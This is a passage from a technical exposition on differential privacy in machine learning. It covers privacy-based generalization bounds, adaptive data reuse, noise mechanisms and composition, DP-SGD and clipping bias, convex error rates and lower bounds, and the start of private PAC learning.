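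When the training error is low, the inequality gives a tighter bound than 10.5 points. If a private algorithm with ε = 0.1 gets 10% of its training patients wrong on average, its expected error on new patients is at most 11.05%. The inequality also rules out anything like the lookup table, because with δ = 0, an algorithm that never errs on its training patients can never err on new ones either. If no algorithm can achieve an error below 11% on new patients, every algorithm with ε = 0.1 must get at least 9.95% of its training patients wrong on average.

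### From the average training set to the actual one

An expected gap is an average over all the training sets the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap is also small with high probability. One of their proofs for pure differential privacy works roughly as follows.

For a fixed model w, a training set is misleading if w's error on it differs from w's population risk by more than 10.2 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, only about two in a billion random training sets of 1,000 patients are misleading for w. But the algorithm may return w *because* the training set is misleading. By Bayes' rule, learning that the algorithm returned w multiplies the probability of a training set S by Pr[w | S] / Pr[w]. With ε = 0.1, group privacy allows this factor to be as large as e^100, which would make the Hoeffding bound useless.

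But that is the worst case over all training sets. In a random training set, the influences of 1,000 independent patients largely cancel, and the factor exceeds e^5, or about 148, for fewer than 1% of training sets. Multiplying two in a billion by 148 gives only about three in ten million. After accounting for the rarer, larger factors, Dwork and colleagues show that the gap exceeds 10.2 points with probability at most 3e^(−nε²), which is about 1 in 7,300 for the hospital.

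Many practical algorithms have δ above zero, and the original theorem covers them only if δ is extremely small. To keep the gap within 18 points with 95% probability, it requires ε of at most 0.045, about 6,500 records, and a δ of about 10^−49. Bassily and colleagues removed this restriction on δ. They proved that if n is at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε², the gap reaches 18ε with probability less than δ/ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0005, this gives the same guarantee but needs about 44,000 records. At ε = 0.1, the theorem is uninformative because its bound is 180 points and the gap can't exceed 100.

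Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an algorithm with these parameters had a 5% chance of a gap of 18 points or more. If it were run on 20 independent training sets, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such gap, so the expected largest gap would be at least 0.64 × 18, or 11.5 points. An observer who knows the true source could then use a private selection rule to pick a run with one of the largest gaps. But the whole procedure, including the observer's choice, is differentially private, and a version of the swap proof limits the expected largest gap to less than 9 points. The chance of a gap of 18 points or more must therefore be below 5%.

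Generalization tolerates a much larger δ than privacy does. With 44,000 records, δ = 0.0005 permits an algorithm to publish the complete records of 22 randomly chosen patients, yet the guarantee on the generalization gap still holds.

### Asking the same data many questions

Dwork and colleagues used privacy only as a tool to prevent false discoveries in science. Standard statistical tests assume that analysts choose their questions before they see the data. In practice, they look at some results and then decide what to test next.

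Even one such decision can cause severe overfitting. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 yes-or-no traits that have nothing to do with the disease. For each trait, the analyst asks the hospital how often it matches the diagnosis among the 1,000 patients. The true rate is 50%, but the sample rate is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. The analyst reverses every trait whose sample rate is below 50% and predicts the disease by a majority vote of all the traits. This vote is right for about 79% of the original patients and 50% of new ones.

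If the hospital adds noise much larger than 1.6 points to each answer, the analyst can no longer tell which way each trait happened to lean, and the vote loses most of its false accuracy. The theorems cover this case because of a property called post-processing, which means that anything computed from the output of a private algorithm, without further access to the data, is equally private. The majority vote is therefore private too, and so is any later question based on the answers, however the analyst chooses it.

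Bassily and colleagues compare how much data is needed to answer k questions about averages, each to within α. The last column uses k = 10,000 and α = 0.05. It leaves out constants, and the bottom row also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Choice of questions | Answers | Records needed grow like | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed beforehand | Exact averages | ln(k)/α² | 3,700 |
| Each may depend on earlier answers | Exact averages | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
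| Each may depend on earlier answers | Averages with privacy noise | √k/α² | 40,000 |

Less accurate answers about the sample can give more accurate answers about the population, because exact answers let the analyst find questions on which the sample is unrepresentative. Dwork and colleagues also describe private methods that can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in n, but these are impractically slow when there are many possible records. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this slowness is unavoidable for much more than n² questions.

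Reusing test data in machine learning can also lead to overfitting. In Kaggle competitions, entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed test set. Dwork and colleagues report that when the organisers rescore the best entries on unused data, the results often reveal substantial overfitting to the first test set. They propose keeping one set of data for ordinary answers and another that the analyst can reach only through a private check. If the check shows that an answer is too far off, the analyst discards the first set and starts a new one. The amount of data required then depends mainly on how often overfitting happens, and only logarithmically on the number of questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) develops the approach for reusing test data.

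### Bounds from information

The other route to generalization starts from the total information that the model carries about its training set. In 2017, Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved that for losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most

√( I(W;S) / 2n ),

where I(W;S) is the mutual information in nats. A rough calculation with normal distributions explains the formula. The training error of a fixed model varies from one training set to another with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). An algorithm creates a gap by choosing its model according to these accidents. Shifting the average of a normal distribution by m standard deviations takes m²/2 nats, so I nats can produce a shift of at most √(2I) standard deviations, and multiplying by 1/(2√n) gives the bound.

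For the rule that learns only a direction from 1,000 patients, the mutual information is one bit, or 0.69 nats, so the generalization gap is at most 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. For the lookup table, the mutual information is 40,001 bits and the bound is 3.7, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

Maximal leakage, which limits how much easier any secret about the data becomes to guess, gives a guarantee for the actual training set and model. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that if the leakage is at most L nats and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − β

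gap ≤ √( (L + ln(1/β)) / n ).

With L = 10, n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.036. With no leakage (L = 0), it would be 0.017, so 10 nats of leakage roughly double the bound.

Differential privacy fits awkwardly into this formula. By group privacy, an ε-private algorithm can leak up to nε nats. Putting nε in place of L gives

gap ≤ √( ε + ln(1/β)/n ),

because the n in the leakage cancels the n in the denominator. At ε = 0.1, the bound stays above 0.316 however many patients the hospital adds. This is three times as large as the bound from the swap proof. The mutual information does better. Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke showed that it is at most nε²/2 for a pure private algorithm on independent records, since the records' influences partly cancel. Xu and Raginsky's bound then becomes ε/2, or 0.05. This halves the bound from the swap proof, but it doesn't shrink with n either.

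### When more data closes the gap

A noisy version of the lookup table shows that the gap itself can fail to shrink. For every possible pair of marker readings, the algorithm tosses a coin to choose a diagnosis. If the readings belong to a training patient, the coin is biased to give the true diagnosis 52.5% of the time. If several patients share the same readings, the coin favors their majority diagnosis, and it is fair if there is a tie. Changing one record changes the probability of any resulting table by a factor of at most 0.525/0.475, or about e^0.1, so the algorithm is private with ε = 0.1.

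If new patients never have exactly the same readings as training patients, the table's expected error is 47.5% on its training set and 50% on new patients. The gap stays at 2.5 points whether the training set has a thousand patients or a billion. A fixed ε therefore can't guarantee, for all algorithms and all data, that the gap shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

The example needs a practically unlimited supply of possible records. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues study the opposite case, where there are finitely many kinds of record and the algorithm ignores their order. Their motivation is clinical data that doctors sort into bands, such as five ranges of blood pressure. Such an algorithm uses only the number of patients in each category. With K categories, there are at most (n + 1)^(K−1) possible sets of counts, so the mutual information is at most (K − 1) ln(n + 1). This bound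 grows far more slowly than n, so the gap tends to zero even without any privacy.

Privacy tightens the bound further. A private algorithm behaves almost identically on training sets with similar counts, so grouping these sets leaves far fewer cases to count in the proof. Combining their results with Xu and Raginsky's formula for K = 100 gives the following bounds on the expected gap.

| Records | Any order-independent algorithm | With ε = 0.1 as well | ε/2, for any kind of data |
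|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

At ε = 0.1, the new bound becomes tighter than the old one only at a little over 100,000 records. It is more useful when privacy is weaker. At ε = 1 with 10,000 records, the new bound is 0.18 and the old one is 0.5.

An order-independent algorithm can generalize well without protecting privacy. For example, it could publish the complete table of counts. With a million patients in 100 categories, that table predicts new patients about as well as old ones, but it could also reveal the only patient in a rare category.

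### Small gaps without privacy

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the training records closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies, and the stored model often contains them in full. Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, analyse such methods as compression schemes, because a few records are enough to reconstruct the model. If ten records out of a million determine the boundary, the other 999,990 serve almost as fresh test data. With 95% probability, their bound keeps the gap between the model's error rates on training data and new data below 3 percentage points. But anyone who obtains the model may be able to read the records of those ten people.

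An algorithm can generalize in the ordinary sense and still leak even more. The hospital's threshold rule could encode all 1,000 records in the later decimal places of its cut-off. It would predict as well as before, but anyone who decoded the digits could build the lookup table from them. Cummings and colleagues therefore define *robust generalization*, which requires that nobody who sees the output can use it to find a function whose average on the training set differs much from its average in the population. Every differentially private algorithm has this property, because post-processing preserves differential privacy, and so do compression schemes that keep only a few records.

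Robust generalization still doesn't protect individuals. Suppose the hospital publishes only whether more than half of its 1,000 patients have the disease. With 95% confidence, that one bit can't help anyone overfit by more than 4.3 points. But if exactly 500 patients are ill, changing one healthy patient's diagnosis flips the answer with certainty, so the release isn't (ε, δ)-differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

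*A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* (2019) identifies a condition much closer to what generalization requires. The condition is that seeing the output rarely changes the distribution of database records by much. For answers that are accurate on the sample, this is essentially equivalent to generalization under repeated questions about averages. Differentially private algorithms satisfy the condition, and so do compression schemes that publish records.

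### Perfect generalization

Cummings and colleagues also define a much stronger property, *perfect generalization*. It requires that someone who knows the source, but has never seen the training set, could simulate the algorithm's output. For all but a fraction β of training sets, the probabilities of the real and simulated outputs must agree up to a factor e^ε and an additive error δ. This resembles low excess memorization, since someone who already knows the source learns almost nothing more from the output. It protects the sample as a whole, which could matter to a hospital that doesn't want to reveal how its patients differ from those elsewhere.

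Even this doesn't imply differential privacy. Their counterexample is an algorithm that takes a list of n zeros and ones and outputs "Strange" if the first half is all ones and the second half all zeros, and "Normal" otherwise. If the entries are independent draws from any single distribution, the probability of "Strange" is at most 2^(−n), so a simulator that always outputs "Normal" almost always matches the algorithm's output. But changing any entry of the one list that produces "Strange" always changes the output to "Normal", so the algorithm violates differential privacy as badly as possible.

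The strictness of differential privacy matters when records are not independent draws. Independent draws would practically never produce a list with 500 sick patients in one block and 500 healthy patients in another, but a hospital with those patients produces exactly that list if it sorts its file by diagnosis. Differential privacy covers that file because its definition applies to every dataset, regardless of how the records were produced.

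An algorithm that generalizes perfectly can be made differentially private by running it on n records drawn at random, with replacement, from its training set of n records. Cummings and colleagues prove that if the original algorithm generalizes perfectly with parameters β, ε and δ, and β and ε are not too large, the new one is (4ε, 16δ + 2β)-differentially private. The proof treats the training set as the source of the data. Perfect generalization holds for every source, so a simulator exists for this one. When two training sets differ in one record, the sample omits that record about 37% of the time, and the two sources can then produce the same sample. Their simulators must therefore behave similarly.

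If a learning algorithm's set of candidate models has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity), the repair also preserves accuracy up to constant factors. Any task that such an algorithm can learn with perfect generalization can therefore also be learned with differential privacy. Strong privacy requires β to be far below 1/n, because β becomes part of the new δ.

In the reverse direction, a pure ε-private algorithm also generalizes perfectly, but with an ε larger by a factor of about √n. For a private algorithm that returns one of two directions from 1,000 patients, ε = 0.1 becomes about 9.4 when β is 0.05. Cummings and colleagues use a noisy majority vote to prove that a loss of this order is sometimes unavoidable. If exactly half the population is ill, the number of ill patients in a sample of 1,000 will typically differ from 500 by about 16. Adding noise of around 10 patients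 hides each person, but the output often still reveals whether most of the sample is ill, which is a fact about neither the population nor any one patient.

### The gap is not the error

The rule that tells every patient they are healthy passes all of these tests, including perfect generalization, because a simulator can copy it exactly without seeing any data. It is still wrong about half the patients. The theorems limit only the difference between error on the sample and error on the population, so both can be high. Bassily and colleagues point out that their result holds even when a private algorithm does badly on its sample, in which case it does about equally badly on the population.

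A small gap between training error and population risk is valuable when the training error is already small. With ε = 0.1, an expected training error of 10% guarantees an expected population risk of at most 11.05%, while a training error of 50% guarantees only that the risk is at most 55.3%. A private model's usefulness therefore depends on how low its training error can go, and the randomness that protects the patients tends to raise that error.

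## How does a private algorithm learn the pattern, and what does the noise cost?

Suppose a hospital has a test result between 0 and 1 for each of its 1,000 patients and wants to estimate the average result in the wider population. It computes its own patients' average, adds a random number, and publishes the total. The random number has to be large enough to hide any one patient's contribution. This protects privacy but adds error to the estimate.

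### The average of a thousand results

Changing one patient's result can move the average by at most 1/1,000. This limit is the average's sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity can change when one record changes.

The Laplace mechanism, from the 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, adds noise whose probability density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Suppose the exact average is 0.412 on one training set and 0.413 on its neighbour. The distances from these two averages to any published value differ by at most 0.001, so the densities at that value differ by a factor of at most e^(0.001/b). With b = 0.001/ε, this limit is e^ε, the most that pure differential privacy allows. In general, b is the sensitivity divided by ε.

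Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 times b, which here is √2/(nε). Even without this noise, the hospital's average would differ slightly from the population's, because the 1,000 patients are only a sample. This sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.016.

| ε | Privacy noise | Sampling error (at most) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
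| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.016 | 0.14 |

Privacy increases the total error by less than half a percent at ε = 1, but makes it nine times as large at ε = 0.01.

Privacy noise falls as 1/(nε), while sampling error falls only as 1/√n. If the hospital had four times as many patients, its sampling error would halve but its privacy noise would fall to a quarter. The two are equal when ε is about 2.8/√n, which is 0.09 for 1,000 patients and 0.003 for a million. Privacy noise adds little error until ε falls close to 1/√n. Below that, it becomes the main source of error, but the hospital can still learn something as long as ε stays well above 1/n.

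This calculation assumes that the patients trust the hospital with their exact results. *Privacy Aware Learning* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) analyses the case where they don't, and each patient disguises their own result before sending it. If every patient adds Laplace noise with b = 1/ε, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of √2/(ε√n). With 1,000 patients and ε = 1, this is 0.045, about 32 times as much as when the hospital adds the noise itself. It also shrinks no faster than the sampling error, so collecting more data never makes it negligible by comparison. For a model with d parameters, Duchi and colleagues find that this kind of privacy reduces the effective number of records from n to roughly nε²/d. With one parameter and ε = 0.1, 1,000 patients provide about as much information as ten would without the added noise.

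### Many numbers at once

Most models have many parameters, and one record can affect all of them. Suppose a larger hospital with 10,000 patients publishes the averages of 100 tests at ε = 0.5. One patient can move each average by 1/10,000. To hide this with Laplace noise, the hospital has to add up the 100 changes, which gives a sensitivity of 0.01. The noise on each average then has a standard deviation of 0.028, compared with a sampling error of at most 0.005.

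Gaussian noise, which follows a normal distribution, depends instead on the straight-line length of the change. A list of 100 changes of 1/10,000 has a length of √100/10,000, or 0.001. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard rule for ε below 1: the noise on each number needs a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times this length. With δ at one in a million, that is 0.011. For d averages, the noise on each one grows with √d instead of d. On a single average, Gaussian noise would be worse than Laplace noise.

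The disadvantage of Gaussian noise is that δ can't be zero. A normal distribution falls off faster and faster away from its centre, so the ratio between an output's probabilities under two neighbouring training sets has no upper limit. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) uses the logarithm of this ratio, called the privacy loss, to measure how strongly an output points to the true training set over its neighbour. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss has a normal distribution, so very large values are possible but extremely rare, and δ covers those rare cases.

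### Using the same records again and again

Training usually takes thousands of steps, and each step reuses the records, so small leaks can add up. Steinke gives the example of an employer who can see how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the number goes up on the day someone joins the company, the employer learns something about that person by comparing two counts that look harmless separately.

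Composition theorems limit the total. If k analyses each satisfy pure differential privacy with parameter ε, all of them together satisfy it with kε, because the probability ratios multiply. This bound is the best possible for pure differential privacy. But in Steinke's example, the output reaches the bound only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^(−k). Ignoring such rare events, at the price of a small δ, gives the much better advanced composition theorem:

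total ε = ½kε² + ε·√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For 10,000 analyses with ε = 0.01 each, adding the ε values gives a total of 100. Advanced composition gives a total of 5.8, with δ set to one in a million. This total is lower because some outputs are evidence for the true training set and others are evidence against it, so the privacy losses partly cancel. When each ε is small, the total under advanced composition grows roughly with the square root of the number of analyses.

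Random sampling helps as well. If each record has only a 1% chance of entering an analysis, and nobody outside knows which records did, a patient can usually count on not being in it. Steinke proves that sampling with probability p changes ε to

ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)),

and δ to pδ. At p = 1%, an ε of 1 becomes 0.017. The records have to enter more or less independently. An algorithm that used the whole file 1% of the time and nothing otherwise would gain no meaningful protection from it.

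### DP-SGD

Engineers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

One could train normally and add noise to the finished model. But it is very hard to work out how much one example can affect the final parameters of a neural network, and Abadi and colleagues point out that enough noise for the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence at every step instead:

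1. Pick a batch by including each of the n examples independently with probability B/n, so that the batch has B examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. If an example's gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
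5. Divide by B and update the parameters using the result.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to a running account, and repeat from step 1.

Clipping each example's gradient puts a known limit on how much that example can change an update. In non-private training, engineers can clip the batch average to stabilise training, but that wouldn't limit each example's influence here, because one enormous gradient could already have determined the average's direction. The privacy guarantee is calculated as if every update were public, so it holds even if an attacker sees the model at every step. It also holds if the attacker wrote all the other training examples.

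The accounting in step 6 makes a large difference to the ε we can prove for the same algorithm. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 10^−5 and batches of 1% of the data, so training uses each example about 100 times. Adding up the steps would give an ε of over 200, while an advanced composition theorem gives 9.34. Their own method, the moments accountant, gives 1.26 by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss for this particular kind of noise.

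The proof assumes that examples enter each batch independently, but Abadi and colleagues say that programmers usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size because this is more efficient.

### One step with a million parameters

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and C and σ are both 1. With batches of 1,000 examples, the noise on each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of 1/1,000. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the noise-batch ratio. Across all million coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1. The average gradient can't be longer than 1, and it reaches that length only if the gradients of all 1,000 examples point in exactly the same direction, so in practice it is shorter than the noise.

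With batches of 100,000 examples, the noise has a length of only about 0.01.

Noise of length 1 does less harm than its length suggests, because it points in a random direction. Its component along the average gradient has a length of only about 0.001, and the rest moves the model in the other 999,999 directions. The noise also tends to cancel over time. After 10,000 steps, the accumulated noise is only about 100 times as long as the noise from one step, while a gradient that kept pointing the same way would have added up to 10,000 times its one-step length.

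In ordinary training, as McKenna and colleagues explain, T steps with batches of B examples give about the same result as B × T steps on one example at a time, up to a certain batch size. This isn't true of private training, because the noise added to the sum is the same size whether the batch contains ten examples or 100,000.

A larger batch also uses each record more often, however, which costs privacy. Abadi and colleagues prove that the noise multiplier has to grow in proportion to (B/n)·√(T ln(1/δ))/ε. Dividing by B gives the noise-batch ratio for C = 1:

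noise-batch ratio ∝ √(T ln(1/δ)) / (nε).

The batch size cancels out, again leaving a factor of 1/(nε). This suggests that batch size doesn't affect the privacy noise for a fixed number of steps. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) prove in *Subsampling is not Magic* that this is true in the limit of infinitely many steps. Larger batches still help in that limit because they represent the data better, which reduces the sampling part of the error.

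With fewer steps, they find that larger batches help even more. One reason is that the formula would give a tiny noise multiplier for small batches, leaving any record in the batch almost unprotected. Sampling can't make up for this, because a 1% sampling rate reduces an ε of 1 to 0.017 but an ε of 10 only to 5.4. The noise multiplier therefore has to stay reasonably large, so the noise-batch ratio rises as the batch shrinks.

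McKenna and colleagues say that privacy noise outweighs the randomness from sampling the batch in most practical settings, so they based their measured scaling laws on the noise-batch ratio. The main drawback of large batches is computing time. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) describes Google's current software, which has tools for the very large batches that private training typically needs. The software also supports newer methods that correlate the noise across steps, so that noise from one step can partly cancel noise from another.

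### Clipping and unusual patients

More data reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove the bias that clipping can cause. Suppose 900 patients have a reading of 0 and 100 have a reading of 10, and the hospital uses DP-SGD to find the average, which is 1. If the loss is half the squared distance, each patient's gradient equals in size the distance between their reading and the current estimate. The estimate settles where the clipped gradients from the two groups cancel out.

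| Limit C | Where the estimate settles, apart from noise |
|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 |

Clipping at C = 1 limits each of the 100 unusual patients to a pull of 1 on the estimate, although they are almost 10 away from it. The common patients are close to the estimate, so clipping doesn't affect them. A hospital with a million patients in the same proportions would get the same wrong answer.

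The noise is proportional to C, so if the hospital raises C from 1 to 9, it removes the bias but makes the noise nine times as large. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes the same trade-off for neural networks, where nobody knows the right limit in advance. For regression models, *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that with a large enough fixed limit, clipping makes no difference in the long run.

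In a classifier, the examples with long gradients are usually the ones the model gets wrong. Lowering the clipping threshold C therefore gives more weight to easy examples and classes and less to hard ones, as *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) explains. Engineers can't safely tune C by training without noise, because the noise can make the task harder and so give more examples long gradients.

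Rare classes have a further disadvantage. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that gradients from the same class tend to point in similar directions, while those from different classes are nearly at right angles. Clipping limits each example's contribution to at most C, so a class's total influence on the model update depends mainly on how many examples it has.

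Some algorithms adjust C during training to keep a chosen fraction of the gradients below it, which can make the problem worse. As the model learns the common examples, their gradients shrink, and C shrinks with them. In a small averaging experiment, *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) shows C falling towards zero until the update is effectively a majority vote. Setting a minimum for C fixed this, and also raised accuracy on the worst-performing class in a benchmark of clothing images. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) instead removes the bias with a schedule that changes the clipping level and the step size together.

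### Error bounds for convex learning

The cost of privacy has a precise answer when the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl and has no false minima. Linear and logistic regression are examples. Suppose that no example's gradient is longer than 1, so that clipping at C = 1 changes nothing, and that the parameters lie within distance 1 of the origin. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, prove that a version of DP-SGD then reaches a population risk that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

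1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ)) / (nε),

where d is the number of parameters. The 1/√n would be there without privacy. The other term is the 1/(nε) law again, multiplied by √d and a factor for δ.

The number of steps T affects the error in two ways. Ignoring constants, stopping after T steps leaves an error of 1/√T because the algorithm hasn't reached the minimum of the loss. The privacy noise adds √T·d·ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²), which increases with T because more steps require more noise at each one. The sum is smallest when T is n²ε²/(d ln(1/δ)), and both terms then equal √(d ln(1/δ))/(nε).

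Earlier work had controlled the training error this well, but not the population risk. The general guarantee that private algorithms generalize gives a weaker bound, about d^(1/4)/√n. With a million records and a million parameters, that is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for the 1/√n term. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues removed this difference by directly analysing how much one record can change the result of gradient descent. For smooth losses, *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) achieves the same rate with computation proportional to n.

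For pure differential privacy, the privacy term is of order d/(nε). Here are the terms for a million records, leaving out constants and using δ = 10^−8 where it applies:

| Parameters d | Without privacy | Added at ε = 1 | Added at ε = 0.1 | Added at ε = 1, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 1 |

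At ε = 1, privacy adds little error until the number of parameters approaches the number of records, n. Under pure differential privacy, the added error becomes large at around √n parameters.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that the dependence on d is unavoidable, using a simple learning problem. Each record is a list of answers to d yes-or-no questions, coded as plus or minus 1/√d. The model is a list of d numbers with length at most 1, and its loss falls as it lines up more closely with the records. The best model points in the direction of the average record. Any model with low enough loss points in nearly the same direction, so it reveals the d averages. Private learning is therefore at least as hard as publishing d averages privately.

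The remaining step is to show that accurate averages expose people, which Steinke proves with a short fingerprinting argument. Suppose 1,000 patients each answer 10,000 questions, and the share of the population that answers yes to each question is a random number between 0 and 1. An algorithm publishes estimates of the patients' averages. An attacker who knows the population shares then gives each person a score. For each question, the attacker subtracts the population share from both the published average and the person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and multiplies the two results. The person's score is the sum of these 10,000 products.

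Someone who wasn't in the data has an expected score of zero, with typical variation of about 0.6 if the published averages are exact. A patient who was in the data has an expected score of about 1.7, because their answers pulled each of the 10,000 averages slightly towards them, and these small shifts add up.

The proof then has three steps:

1. If the published averages are accurate, the patients' scores must add up to at least a constant times d, however the algorithm computed them.
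2. If the typical error of each average is α, and this is larger than the sampling error, an outsider's score typically varies by about α√d.
3. Differential privacy makes each patient look almost like an outsider. For small ε and negligible δ, a patient's expected score can be at most about ε times that variation, so all n scores add up to at most about nεα√d.

Both limits on the total can hold only if α is at least a constant times √d/(nε). For 1,000 patients, 10,000 questions and ε = 0.1, Steinke's theorem implies that every private algorithm has a typical error of at least 0.059 on some dataset. The error required may be much larger. With δ = 10^−5, the standard rule gives Gaussian noise a standard deviation of 4.8, which is too large to be useful for averages between 0 and 1. The upper and lower bounds on the error grow in the same way, but they can be far apart for a particular hospital.

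Answering ½ to every question is never off by more than ½, so no lower bound of this kind can exceed ½, and Steinke's goes up to only 0.1. An attacker can also use the scores in practice to find out whether someone was in a dataset. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) reports that Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman later refined the argument to include the factor √ln(1/δ).

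Pure differential privacy has a larger lower bound, of order d/(nε). It follows from what *Better and Simpler Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (2023) calls a packing argument. One can choose exponentially many lists of d answers so that any two lists differ in many places. Each list defines a dataset in which m patients gave those answers and the other patients' records are the same in every dataset. Any two of these datasets therefore differ in at most m records. By group privacy, an output that is likely on one dataset must have a probability of at least about e^(−mε) on every other. If the algorithm could tell all the datasets apart, these probabilities would add up to more than 1 on any one dataset unless m was at least of order d/ε. When m is smaller, the algorithm must fail to distinguish some of the datasets, which means errors of order d/(nε).

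### When the number of parameters matters less

Real gradients often have much less variety than the hard problem, whose d questions have unrelated answers. If all the gradients lie in a known space of k dimensions, the algorithm needs to add noise only within that space, so the length of the noise grows with √k instead of √d. In the earlier example with a million parameters and batches of 1,000, a space of 1,000 dimensions would reduce that length from 1 to about 0.03. *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) uses this idea for neural networks by releasing a noisy projection of the gradient, and the usual privacy accounting still applies. The algorithm must either choose the space without looking at the private records or count the choice toward the total privacy loss.

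The error added by privacy also depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction at least as fast as some fixed parabola, a small error in the parameters raises it only by about the square of that error. For such losses, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta prove that the privacy term for training error is of order d/(n²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors and the curvature. With 10,000 parameters, a million records and ε = 1, that is about 10^−8, compared with 10^−4 for convex losses in general.

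Other assumptions make the cost higher. The bounds above require a limit on the gradient of every possible example, but in linear regression, for instance, one patient with an extreme measurement can produce an enormous gradient. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, assumes only that the average of the k-th power of the gradient's length is finite. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible privacy term under pure differential privacy is then

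(d/(nε))^(1 − 1/k).

With 100 parameters, a million records and ε = 1, this is 0.001 for k = 4 and 0.01 for k = 2, compared with 0.0001 with a firm limit.

Algorithms that clip gradients at every step can't reach this rate under pure differential privacy, because they take many steps and the favourable composition theorems don't apply. Lowy instead replaces each example's loss function with the largest function below it that is nowhere steeper than a chosen limit. The algorithm finds the minimum, adds noise to it, and repeats this in a smaller region around the noisy answer. It needs only a few rounds to approach each minimum, so the total privacy loss stays acceptable even when the losses from each round are simply added together. It is the first algorithm to reach this rate in a practical amount of computing time.

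None of these bounds covers neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. DP-SGD gives neural networks an equally strong privacy guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, but we have no comparable theory of their error. *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2025) lists the best possible rates for private learning with non-convex losses as an open problem.

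## How many more examples does a private learner need?

For a convex loss with d parameters, privacy adds an error of about √d/(nε), so a hospital can calculate how many extra records it needs to reduce that error to an acceptable level. No single formula gives the number of extra examples for learning in general. It depends on the set of models the algorithm chooses from, and ranges from almost none to infinitely many.

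### Learning a cut-off

Theorists usually study this question using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows a class of candidate rules, one of which labels every patient correctly. It receives n labelled records and, whatever their source, must return a model whose population risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − β. The smallest n that makes this possible is the sample complexity of the class.

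Suppose patients are ill exactly when their reading of a blood marker is at or above a cut-off that the hospital doesn't know. Without a privacy requirement, the hospital can estimate the cut-off as the lowest reading among its ill patients. This misclassifies only people whose readings lie between the true cut-off and the estimate. The error is therefore below 10% if the training set includes anyone from the tenth of the population just above the true cut-off. The chance that none of n patients comes from that tenth is 0.9^n, which falls below 5% at n = 29. So 29 records are enough for 10% error with 95% confidence, whether the marker has ten possible readings or infinitely many. But this method isn't private, because the estimate is one patient's exact reading.

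Without privacy, the number of examples needed is proportional to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of records that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs can label any single reading as ill or healthy, but no cut-off labels the lower of two different readings ill and the higher one healthy. The VC dimension of cut-offs is therefore 1.

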